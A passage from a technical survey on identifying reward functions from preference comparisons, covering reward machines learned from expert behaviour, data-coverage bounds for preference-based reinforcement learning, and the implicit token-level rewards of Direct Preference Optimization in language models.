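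*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) includes a related condition as an axiom. The paper starts from preferences between lotteries over histories of any length. If these preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, one can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on the entire history.

To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues also require that placing a step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the two histories. Earlier steps can then affect later differences only by shrinking them, so no further memory is necessary. They prove that a Markov reward with this step-dependent discounting exists exactly when the preferences satisfy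 all these axioms. The reward is then unique up to a positive factor, which rules out shaping, because the histories they compare, like the segments in the previous section, can differ in length and can be empty.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that some preferences, even though they are Markov in its sense, need a second signal, a reward multiplier, in addition to additive reward. When the exit gap is 2 after A and 4 after B, an additive reward with a constant γ needs two memory values at M, but one value is enough with a multiplier that doubles all rewards after the step from B to M.

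### When the update rule is unknown

We have assumed so far that the person fitting the reward knows what the memory records. If they don't, two candidate rewards may use different memories, $u$ and $w$. Both rewards are Markov in the triple $(s, u, w)$, so if they fit the same comparisons, they differ by a potential over these triples. They agree on every contrast in this environment, but their automata may differ.

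Some of the differences are harmless, such as when two machines have the same nodes under different names, or when one machine has two nodes that do the same job. Other differences matter once the environment changes. If no door connects rooms A and C, comparisons can't show whether an agent that goes straight from A to C should have to start its round again. If a door is later installed, machines that fitted the data equally well will differ on this.

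Visiting every node is not enough to identify the machine. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows this with two models of a maze in which the agent can wait or run. In one model, the agent sees a cue, left or right, and running reveals the same cue again at the end of the corridor. In the other, every observation is a coin flip. If the agent always waits, it reaches each of the two nodes that store a cue with probability one half, yet the models predict the same observations. A single run would shift the odds between the models, but the paper proves that no amount of data from waiting does.

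Their paper is about what happens in an environment rather than about preferences, but comparisons can fail in the same way, for example, when the labeller saw both routes to M but never BY.

### Learning a machine from an expert's behaviour

Shehab and colleagues infer the machine from the actions of an expert who knows the current node and maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and the label of every cell, but sees neither rewards nor nodes. The data are the expert's action probabilities in each cell after each possible sequence of labels, up to some length.

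Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same action probabilities after every label sequence, whatever its length. Such data can identify a machine only up to policy equivalence, and Shehab and colleagues aim to find an equivalent machine with as few nodes as possible.

Shehab and colleagues use the fact that if the expert acts differently in the same cell after two label sequences, the sequences must have led to different nodes. For example, an expert in room A heads for B after the sequence A but for C after the sequence ABA. They call such a pair of sequences a negative example.

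The algorithm passes the negative examples to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. For each label and each pair of nodes, a variable records whether the label leads from one node to the other. The constraints require every label to lead from each node to exactly one node, and the sequences in each negative example to end at different nodes. If the time spent in a room doesn't matter, another constraint prevents a repeated label from moving the machine again. The algorithm starts with one node and adds more until the solver finds a solution. It then infers rewards for the resulting product states with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

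How long do the label sequences have to be? Shehab and colleagues prove that the length

$$l = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

is always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of nodes. The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. Together with the agent's position, the two nodes can form at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations, so on any longer path some combination occurs twice. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences does not change where the path ends. If a long negative example refutes the candidate, a short one must therefore do so too.

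For the patrol with at most four nodes, the formula gives 16 × 16 = 256, but length 6 was enough in the experiment. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the names of the three non-starting nodes. The experiment with a hallway (H) between the rooms used length 9. The shortest sequence that leads to the last node is then AHBHC instead of ABC.

In another task, a robot had to stack blocks in configuration *a* and then in configuration *b* without passing through configuration *d*. Success led to a node where the reward was always 1. Passing through *d* gave a single reward of 0.2 and then led to a node where the reward was always 0. The expert acted at random in both nodes because its actions there made no difference. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. When they allowed three, a smaller machine fitted, and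 it was unique up to renaming.

The condition on continuations explains why three nodes can be enough. After either success or failure, all continuations have the same return. The differences between continuations are therefore zero in both cases, so the two kinds of history can share a memory value. The reward for the step that leads to this value can account for the difference between success and failure.

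*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the published version of the paper, adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

### From policies to comparisons

Comparisons are a different kind of data from an expert's policy, and their counterpart of a negative example is a pair of histories after which the labeller's contrast between the same two continuations differs. If transitions are random, such contrasts can separate histories that an expert's behaviour does not, just as they separated the two rewards on the slippery floor.

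The argument about combined nodes also bounds how long the compared trajectories need to be, as long as the agent can reach the end of the episode from every state. Let $N$ be the number of non-terminal states times $u_{\max}^2$. The agent can reach any reachable combination within $N - 1$ steps, and can end the episode from any reachable combination within $N$ steps. Every reachable transition between combinations therefore appears in some complete trajectory of at most $2N$ steps. If two rewards with at most $u_{\max}$ memory values each agree on all contrasts between trajectories up to this length, the difference between them is a potential over the combinations, and they also agree on all contrasts between longer trajectories.

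### Learning the labels as well

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The observer sees only which cells the agent visited and how it acts after each path, and the solver searches for the labelling and the machine together. A length of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ is still sufficient, by the same argument. In the patrol task, paths of length 9 were enough to recover the four rooms and the machine up to 36 renamings, six for the nodes times six for the labels.

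These paths produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Most were redundant, so the researchers also tried choosing the data actively. They began with all paths up to length 6, which left 1,152 candidates. The algorithm then took a sample of candidates and looked for pairs of longer paths to the same cell that about half the sample mapped to the same node and the other half to different nodes. If the expert acted differently after the two paths, the algorithm could rule out every candidate that mapped them to the same node. By length 13, up to 96.6 per cent of the runs had found the correct set of 36, using about 292,000 negative examples. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

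Shehab and colleagues assume access to the expert's exact action probabilities after any path. They call the work a foundational step and leave open how robust it is to finite data.

### Learning a machine from preference queries

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn machines from comparisons, though not from comparisons of returns. Their algorithm, REMAP, chooses two label sequences and asks an error-free teacher which is better or whether they are equally good. REMAP can also propose a complete machine. The teacher then either confirms it or gives a sequence that the machine gets wrong, along with the correct value for that sequence.

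REMAP keeps a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. Each entry is an unknown number, the value of that beginning and ending joined together. The teacher's answers order these numbers and show which are equal. REMAP merges beginnings with identical rows into one node. Once the table is complete and consistent, a constraint solver finds values that fit the order, and REMAP proposes the resulting machine.

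If the smallest correct machine has $n$ nodes and $q$ possible outputs, REMAP needs at most $n + q - 1$ proposals. The number of preference queries grows at most in proportion to $mn^2 \ln(mn^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. Hsiung and colleagues attach outputs to nodes instead of arrows, so the patrol machine needs a fifth node for a round the agent has just completed. With two outputs, 0 and 1, REMAP therefore needs at most six proposals for this machine.

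A person comparing clips could hardly check a whole automaton, so Hsiung and colleagues also let the teacher test each proposed automaton on random sequences. For 95 per cent confidence that an accepted automaton is wrong on at most 1 per cent of sequences, the teacher must test the first proposal on 369 sequences and later proposals on more. In 14 tasks from two grid worlds, the share of runs that found the correct automaton approached 1 as the number of test sequences increased. The teacher must still know the correct value of any sequence on which a proposal fails.

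REMAP's teacher compares the machine's outputs at the end of each sequence, not the sums of the rewards along them. In the patrol task, ABCD has an output of 1, but ABCDA has an output of 0 because its last step only begins a new round. The teacher therefore prefers ABCD, while a labeller who compares undiscounted returns would call them equal, since both contain one completed round. Comparing outputs is like comparing single steps, each in the context of its history, so potential shaping would change the answers. REMAP can identify the reward at each node because it uses these output comparisons and the exact values that come with counterexamples, neither of which is available from comparisons of returns.

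## Which trajectories the data must cover

The results for Markov rewards assumed that the labeller compares every complete trajectory with every other, but a real labeller sees only a selection. Some selections determine a Markov reward as fully as the whole set would, while others include every transition and still don't show which action is better. The simplest case to analyse has a limited selection of trajectories but unlimited labels for each compared pair, which reveal the pair's exact contrast.

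### Counting transitions

Like Kim and colleagues, we can describe a trajectory by counting what happens in it. Let the vector $c(\zeta)$ have one entry for each transition, the sum of $\gamma^t$ over all steps $t$ at which the transition occurs. The return is then an inner product:

$$G(\zeta) = c(\zeta) \cdot R = \sum_{(s,a,s')} c_{(s,a,s')}(\zeta)\, R(s,a,s').$$

Comparing $\zeta_1$ with $\zeta_2$ reveals $(c(\zeta_1) - c(\zeta_2)) \cdot R$. Another reward $R'$ fits the same data if and only if $R' - R$ has zero inner product with the difference vector of every compared pair. If all episodes begin in the same state, potential shaping and changes to unreachable transitions always meet this condition. Coverage is complete when no other changes to the reward meet it.

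To check this, one can compute the rank of the difference vectors, which is the number of them that are linearly independent. Coverage is complete if the rank equals the number of independent contrasts that comparisons of all trajectories would supply, which is 2 in the environment with A, B and M. These are three of its difference vectors:

| Compared pair | Start to A | Start to B | A to M | B to M | Exit x | Exit y | Contrast |
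|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX minus AY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| AX minus BX | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AX minus BY | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |

The first two rows are independent, so comparing AX, AY and BX gives complete coverage. The return of BY then follows from the other three returns. If those are 5, 3 and 2 respectively, BY's must be 0.

Suppose the labeller compares only AX and BY. All six transitions appear in the data, but the rank is 1. The contrast of 5 is the sum of the route gap and the exit gap, and the data don't determine how to split it. A route gap of 6 and an exit gap of −1 fit as well as the true gaps of 3 and 2. AY is the best trajectory under that alternative reward, so an agent optimizing it leaves by exit y and loses 2 in true reward.

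The choice of which trajectories to compare also matters. If the labeller sees all four trajectories but only compares AX with AY and BX with BY, both comparisons have the same difference vector, so they determine the exit gap but not the route gap.

Incomplete coverage may still be enough for a particular decision. The data determine the difference in return between two trajectories whenever the difference between their count vectors is a linear combination of the difference vectors in the data. The same test applies to two policies, using the difference between their average count vectors.

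If the data don't settle a decision, limits on the size of rewards may help. When every reward in the example lies between 0 and 2, the route gap can be at most 4, so a contrast of 5 between AX and BY implies an exit gap of at least 1. The agent should then take exit x. When rewards can be as large as 4, the exit gap can be anything from −3 to 4. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit. Always taking exit x can lose up to 3, and always taking exit y can lose up to 4. An agent that goes to A and then takes exit x with probability 4/7 loses at most 12/7, or about 1.7, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

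### Two measures of coverage

With finitely many noisy labels, the fitted reward will be slightly wrong even on the trajectories in the data. The question is how much larger its errors can be on the trajectories that the trained agent will produce. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two ways of measuring the distance between the policy μ that collected the data and a target policy π. Trajectory concentrability is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to a complete trajectory:

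$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}.$$

State-action concentrability uses the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$:

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{P_\pi(s_h = s, a_h = a)}{P_\mu(s_h = s, a_h = a)}.$$

A high ratio means the target policy often does something rare in the data. The second ratio is never larger than the first, because the probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it.

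The trajectory ratio can be much larger than the state-action ratio. Suppose the earlier agent, whose choices don't affect which states it passes through, makes 20 choices instead of ten. The data come from random choices, and the target policy always makes the same 20 choices. Random choices produce the target's trajectory once in $2^{20}$ episodes on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,048,576. But they match the target's action half the time at any given step, so the state-action ratio is 2.

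If the reward depends on a window of the last $k$ choices, the states in the second formula must be product states. Random data match the target's last $k$ choices once in $2^k$ times, so the ratio is $2^k$, which equals the trajectory ratio when $k = 20$.

| Window | State-action ratio | Contrasts | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Markov) | 2 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 | 7,800 |
| 3 | 8 | 75 | 15,000 |
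| 5 | 32 | 271 | 54,200 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6,143 | 1,228,600 |
| 20 (full history) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 209,715,000 |

The last column gives a large-sample estimate of the number of comparisons needed to measure the target policy's advantage over random behaviour with a standard error of 0.1. It assumes β = 1, pairs of random trajectories, and returns so close together that the labeller is nearly indifferent. Each comparison then gives the same amount of information about every contrast, and the number needed is 200 times the number of contrasts. At four seconds per comparison, this means about four and a half hours of continuous labelling for the Markov reward and about 27 years for the fully history-dependent reward.

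### Why covering single steps can be enough

Jia and colleagues prove that for Markov rewards the state-action ratio is enough to bound the error, up to powers of the number of steps $H$. The trajectory ratio is not needed, even though a labeller who judges whole trajectories never reveals the reward for a single step.

Their first theorem assumes that the labels are exact returns. Rewards have the form $R(s,a)$, every return lies between 0 and 1, there is no discounting, and each state occurs at only one step. The true reward belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, and $\hat{r}$ is the candidate that best fits the returns of $n$ trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

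$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \mu)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected return, $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ is its expected return under the fitted reward, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". If the trajectory ratio replaced $C_{\text{sa}}$, the 20-choice example with a Markov reward would need 524,288 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

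The theorem rests on what Jia and colleagues call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. For any function $f$ of state and action, let $f(\tau)$ be its sum along the trajectory τ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[f(\tau)^2\right] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \mu)\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[f(\tau)^2\right].$$

To prove the theorem, let $f$ be the fitted reward minus the true reward. A good fit makes $f(\tau)$ small on most trajectories in the data, but the errors on single steps might be large and cancel, such as +3 on the way to M and −3 at the exit. By the lemma, such errors also largely cancel on the target policy's trajectories.

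The proof begins with a state $s$ that appears often in the data. How the agent reached $s$ has no effect on what it does next. If the sum of $f$ after $s$ varied a lot, the total would therefore vary a lot too, whatever had come before. Since the total is almost always near zero, the sum after $s$ must be nearly the same every time, and the sum before $s$ must be close to the negative of that value.

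The sum of errors before $s$ is therefore close to a number that depends only on $s$. This number is an approximate version of the potential Φ(s) that Skalse and colleagues obtained by swapping beginnings and continuations. On any step that the data take often enough, the error $f(s,a)$ must be close to Φ(s′) − Φ(s). On those steps, a Markov reward that nearly fits the data therefore differs from the true one by approximately potential shaping.

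The target policy may also take steps that are rare in the data, but at each step its chance of doing so is at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times the chance in the data. On trajectories without such steps, the potentials cancel as usual and only a sum of small errors remains. One factor of $H$ in $H^3$ comes from the $H$ chances to take a rare step, and the other two come from the lemma, which squares a sum of $H$ errors.

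*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a sharper inequality by Yuan and colleagues, which has a factor of $H$ instead of $H^3$ and no hidden constant. The inequality bounds the square of the average error instead of the average squared error, and this is enough to predict a policy's expected return.

### Data collected by a policy with memory

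The proof uses the Markov assumption twice. It requires the reward errors to depend only on the current state and action, and it requires the policy that collected the data to choose its actions without regard to the past.

Suppose half the data are AX and the other half BY. Every step of AY appears in half the episodes, so the state-action ratio for a policy that always produces AY is 2. But a reward with a route gap of 6 and an exit gap of −1 fits the data perfectly and overestimates AY's advantage over BY by 3. The lemma would rule out this error, but it doesn't apply because the exit in these data depends on the route. A policy that tossed one coin at the start and another at M would produce all four trajectories, and comparing them would reveal the error.

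A developer could produce such data unintentionally, for example by showing the labeller only the best and worst trajectories in a batch. In this environment, those are AX and BY.

If the state includes the route, the last step of AY becomes "exit y at M after A". This step never occurs in the data, so the ratio is infinite, which shows the gap in coverage. The theorem applies only if the state includes every part of the history that the reward or the data-collecting policy depends on.

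*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives lower bounds showing that state-action coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even when the reward is a function of state and action. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites these bounds as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential. The bounds do not contradict the positive theorems by Jia and colleagues and by Ren and Xie, because those theorems assume that a Markov policy collected the data, while the bounds allow data of any kind. Without the Markov assumption, AX and BY already form a counterexample.

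*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) shows how hard the problem can be in a related task, predicting a target policy's expected return from episodes recorded under another policy. An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. Two candidate environments differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue, and the final reward depends on the lane. The target policy always continues. The recording policy's choices depend on which gate the agent used last, if any. Under this policy, every action has probability at least 1/6 at each step, and the agent visits both lanes often.

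However, any gate erases the effect of the first action, so only episodes without a gate help to distinguish the environments. Each additional step reduces the share of such episodes by a third. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 episodes of 4 steps, but 143,982 episodes of 24 steps. If the target policy collects the data itself, seven episodes are enough. Jajoo notes that adding the recording policy's memory to the state would reveal the difficulty, because the memory value "no gate yet" becomes very rare. The unknown here is a transition rather than a reward, but, as with AX and BY, checking the coverage of single states does not reveal what is missing.

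### Memory values that the data rarely reach

For a finite-memory reward, the theorem applies to product states. Suppose only 1 per cent of the compared trajectories in the coffee task include picking up the coffee. A policy that always delivers coffee then has a ratio of at least 100, however well the data cover the building. The number of memory values matters less than how often each one appears in the data.

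Ren and Xie study an extreme case in which a task succeeds only if the agent makes the right choice at every step. An additive reward for this task needs only one bit of memory, to record whether all choices so far were right. But random behaviour gets 20 choices right on average only once in $2^{20}$ episodes, so the ratio for the final product state is again 1,048,576. The ratio over ordinary states is at most 2, so it doesn't show how poorly the data cover success.

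They prove that no learning method can avoid needing this much data when it doesn't know the right choices in advance. For 20 steps, a learner that sees only whether each recorded trajectory succeeded needs at least 262,144 trajectories to bring its expected loss below 1/8, where success is worth 1. Learning from comparisons would take at least 131,072 pairs, which is also 262,144 trajectories, because someone who knew the outcomes could simulate the labeller's choices.

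### What comparisons add to the cost

Jia and colleagues extend their theorem from exact returns to Boltzmann comparisons with β = 1. Both trajectories in each pair come from μ, all returns lie between 0 and $V$, and $\hat{r}$ is the candidate reward that makes the labeller's $n$ choices most likely. Let Δ be the true contrast between a trajectory from policy π and one from policy π′, and let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the same contrast under $\hat{r}$. With probability at least 1 − δ,

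$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta| \lesssim H^{3/2}\, V e^{2V} \sqrt{\frac{\max\{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\mu),\, C_{\text{sa}}(\pi',\mu)\}\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof joins the two trajectories in a pair end to end, so that the agent runs through the environment twice, and reverses the sign of the reward error in the second half. The error in the contrast is then a sum along a single trajectory of $2H$ steps, so the lemma applies.

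The new factor $V e^{2V}$ reflects how rarely the labeller errs when one trajectory is much better. Jia and colleagues say that exponential dependence on the range of returns is a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model, but the exponent in the bound looks pessimistic. Under the bound, raising $V$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 220 million, whereas measuring a single gap of 5 directly takes only about 30 times as many comparisons as measuring a gap of 1 to the same precision.

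Intermediate trajectories further reduce the number of comparisons needed. The gap of 5 between AX and BY is the sum of a gap of 2 between AX and AY and a gap of 3 between AY and BY. If the labeller divides the comparisons well between these two pairs, measuring the total gap takes about 40 per cent as many comparisons as measuring it directly between AX and BY. Data that contain only excellent and terrible trajectories are therefore inefficient even where they determine the answer.

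When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the state-action ratio is at most 2, Ren and Xie prove that learning a policy within ε of the best from scalar labels can require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $H$ is the episode length. Their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. When the learner sees every step's reward, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hard case has one state at each step and two actions, like the 20-choice example, so the extra factor of $H$ comes from having one label for the whole trajectory, not from difficulty in exploring.

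For comparisons, they prove an upper bound that depends on $H$ in the same way, apart from constants that describe the comparison model. Returns in their setting can be as large as $H$, so those constants may also grow with episode length unless β shrinks to compensate.

### Covering one policy or all of them

The theorems bound the error for a given target policy, but a developer usually trains the agent on the fitted reward and doesn't know in advance which policy will result. Training favours policies whose return the fitted reward overestimates. Jia and colleagues' simplest guarantee therefore requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce.

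Suppose the labeller compares only AX with BX. If the two routes are equally common in the data, a policy that always produces AX has a state-action ratio of 2. A policy that produces AY has an infinite ratio, because exit y never occurs in the data. If the fitted reward for exit y happens to be high, the agent will take it.

Pessimistic methods need the data to cover only the best policy. They score each policy under the least favourable reward that fits the data, then choose the policy with the highest score. If all rewards in the example lie between 0 and 2, AX is 3 better than BX under every reward that fits, while AY could be only 1 better, so the method chooses AX. Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for exact returns, and Ren and Xie prove one for comparisons as well. Pessimism keeps the agent from choosing unseen actions that look good by accident, but the agent will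 also pass over an unseen action that is better.

In the 20-choice example, random data cover every deterministic policy equally well. If the data instead come from a policy that makes the target's choice 90 per cent of the time, the target's state-action ratio falls from 2 to 1.1, but the ratio for a policy that always makes the opposite choices rises to 10.

### Choosing what to compare

A developer who can still collect data can choose which trajectories to compare. With exact labels, a new pair adds information only if its difference vector is not a linear combination of those already in the data. In the 20-choice example with a Markov reward, 21 well-chosen trajectories out of about a million are enough.

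*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for noisy comparisons that doesn't require the developer to know in advance what the data are missing. In each round, it looks for a reward and value estimates that fit the data reasonably well and make the best policy look as good as possible relative to a fixed reference policy. For each $h$ from 1 to $H$, it then runs this optimistic policy for $h$ steps, switches to the reference policy for the rest of the episode, and asks the labeller to compare the result with a trajectory from the reference policy alone.

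In the example, suppose the reference policy produces BY and the optimistic policy produces AX. Switching from the optimistic policy to the reference policy after the first or second step gives AY, and switching after the third gives AX. The labeller therefore compares AY with BY and AX with BY, which together determine both gaps. Comparing only the two complete policies would determine just the sum of the gaps.

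The number of comparisons needed grows with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and with the environment's coverability, the lowest state-action ratio that a single data distribution could achieve against all policies at once. Chen and colleagues also show that the reward and the value estimates have to be fitted together, because an algorithm that first fits a reward and then plans optimistically with it can get stuck collecting uninformative data forever.

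Even with well-chosen data, a reward with longer memory requires more coverage. In the 20-choice example, coverability is 2 for a Markov reward and $2^k$ for a reward that depends on a window of $k$ choices, the same values as for random data. If the reward may depend on the whole history, even the best set of comparisons must include all 1,048,576 trajectories.

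## Language models, where the state is the whole text

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time and finishes with a special end token. To train the model on human preferences, developers usually show a labeller two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the writing as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, each action appends a token, and the end token leads to a terminal state. The only randomness is in the model's own choices, and there is no discounting.

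A reward $r(s, a)$ in this process is Markov because it depends only on the current state and the next token. The state contains the whole history, so the reward may depend on everything written so far, and the Markov assumption excludes no reward. The proof that reduced history potentials to state potentials relied on comparing different ways of reaching the same state. Here two different partial answers to a prompt never lead to the same state, so there is nothing to compare, and the potential can take a separate value for every partial answer. It can also take a separate value for every prompt, since the labeller never compares answers to different prompts.

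Suppose a language model writes out the routes in the example with A, B and M. After two tokens the text is either "AM" or "BM", so the single state M becomes two states. A Markov reward then has eight values instead of six, with five free directions and three contrasts, the same as when reward could depend on the history.

Comparisons between real answers determine even less about the reward. In the example, exits x and y both end the episode, so comparisons determine the difference between their rewards after A. A language model's answer ends only with the end token. Every other token leads to an unfinished text with its own free potential. Unless a length limit cuts answers off, preferences between whole answers therefore do not determine the difference in reward between any two possible next tokens.

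### How Direct Preference Optimization picks a potential

The older way to train on preferences fits a reward model that scores complete answers, then applies reinforcement learning with the whole score given at the end token. The training also penalises the language model for diverging from a reference model, usually the version before this stage of training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model. It compares each answer's probability under the language model with its probability under the reference model, and adjusts the language model to raise this ratio for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Both kinds of answer can become less likely during training, as long as the rejected ones fall further.

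Rafailov and colleagues showed that the resulting model implicitly contains a reward for every token. Their Definition 1 calls two rewards equivalent if some potential Φ satisfies

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Taken literally, this would make all rewards equivalent, because a potential that depends on the history can turn any reward into any other. The potential must also be zero at the end of every answer, and their theorem includes this condition for its own potential.

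To see where the token rewards come from, let λ be the strength of the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the labeller's reliability.) The trained model π maximises the expected sum of

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected value of this sum from state $s$ onward. Choosing token $a$ brings the reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a state worth $V^*(s')$. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by the exponential of $(r(s,a) + V^*(s'))/\lambda$, then divides by $\exp(V^*(s)/\lambda)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

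$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The left side is the score DPO implicitly gives a token, and the right side is the reward after shaping with the potential $V^*$. Over a complete answer, the scores add up to the return minus $V^*(s_0)$. This term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so the scores fit the labeller's choices exactly as well as $r$ does.

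Their Theorem 1 states that every equivalence class of rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model contains a reward of this log-ratio form, so DPO can represent any preferences that a token reward can. The labeller's choices fit every reward in a class equally well, but fixing the reference model and λ leaves only one of this form. This is because probabilities must add up to 1, which determines the potential at every state, working backwards from the ends of the answers.

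The table gives four sets of token rewards for the example. In both DPO columns, λ is 1 and the reference model writes x and y equally often. Those two columns differ in how often the reference model writes A.

| Token | Original reward | All at the end | DPO, reference writes A 50% of the time | DPO, reference writes A 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2.36 | −2.99 |
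| M after A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x after A | 2 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| y after A | 0 | 3 | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| x after B | 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| y after B | 0 | 0 | −1.43 | −1.43 |

All four columns produce the same preferences between complete answers. In the last column, A's reward is almost zero because the reference model nearly always writes it. M's reward under DPO is zero because no other token can follow A or B. If λ shrinks towards zero, the best token at each point scores 0 and every other token scores minus the return lost by choosing it, which is −3 for B.

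### What a token score measures

A score of 0.01 for A measures how much the model's prospects improved when it wrote A, given a particular reference model and penalty. The labeller may still care a lot about A.

In a related result, Jia and colleagues prove that one can train on the advantages of any policy, good or bad, and still get the same best policy. The advantage of an action under a policy is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy from the start. In the token process, each policy's advantages are the original reward after shaping, so they are another set of token scores that fits the same preferences. Jia and colleagues also prove that using the expected return after each action as its reward, without the subtraction, can produce a worse policy.

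Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic mistake halfway through, and the labeller cares only about the final answer. Consider two models that each had an 80 per cent chance of finishing correctly before the mistake. After it, the chance might drop to 70 per cent for a model that often catches such mistakes, and to 10 per cent for one that never rechecks its work. The advantage of the mistaken step is then about −0.1 for the first model and −0.7 for the second. Developers can estimate either number by having that model finish the solution many times from just before and just after the mistake. No such procedure reveals what the step itself was worth to the labeller, because any amount of reward can be moved between that step and later ones without changing any preference.

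### Covering whole answers

Using the whole text as the state also makes it harder to learn from a limited number of comparisons. When rewards are Markov and paths merge, the data only has to cover single steps well. Jia and colleagues remark that in the token process the last state contains the whole trajectory, so state-action concentrability essentially reduces to trajectory concentrability.

Suppose the data come from the reference model, and the trained model gives every token of a 100-token answer 1.1 times its reference probability. If the state recorded only the position in the answer, and the model's choices didn't depend on earlier tokens, the state-action ratio between the two models would be 1.1 at each of those steps. With the whole text as the state, the ratio at the last step is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. Jia and colleagues prove an error bound for DPO that uses the state-action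 ratio, but they expect it to improve on trajectory-level bounds mainly in settings such as robotics, where states are Markov without containing the whole past.

The penalty for straying from the reference limits the damage. An ideal DPO model multiplies the reference probability of a complete answer by $\exp((G - V^*(s_0))/\lambda)$. If all returns lie within a range of 1 and λ is 0.1, this factor is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, however long the answer is. At λ = 0.01 the limit is $e^{100}$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

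### Restrictions that would narrow the class

A developer might treat each reasoning step, or each turn of a dialogue, as a single action. This makes episodes shorter, but if the state is still the whole text, the potentials are still history potentials. For example, if solutions have five steps with four options at each, there are 1,024 possible solutions. Comparing them gives 1,023 contrasts and leaves 341 free directions in the reward function.

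The Markov assumption starts to restrict the reward function when different texts count as the same state. If the reward for a step depends only on its position and the option chosen, the 1,364 step rewards reduce to 20. Comparisons then determine 15 contrasts, which give how much better one option is than another at each step. The remaining 5 directions are free, so comparisons can't determine, for example, how much of the total belongs to step two rather than step three, since a constant can move between them.

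In some tasks, it is plausible to treat different texts as the same state. Two derivations may reach the same equation by different routes, and a labeller may judge the rest of the solution without regard to the route. In a dialogue, the state could be a finite memory of what the user has asked for and which requests the model has met. Either assumption is partly testable, because the labeller should prefer one continuation to another by the same amount after any two texts that share a state.

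One could also require the reward to be a sum of terms, one per token, each depending on features of the text up to that token. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that this excludes nothing if the features determine exactly which tokens came before. Their Lemma C.1 takes any score $h$ for complete answers, extends it to partial ones, and gives each token the change in $h$ that it causes. These changes add up to the score of the complete answer. The values of $h$ for partial answers can be anything, which is the same freedom as in choosing the history potential.

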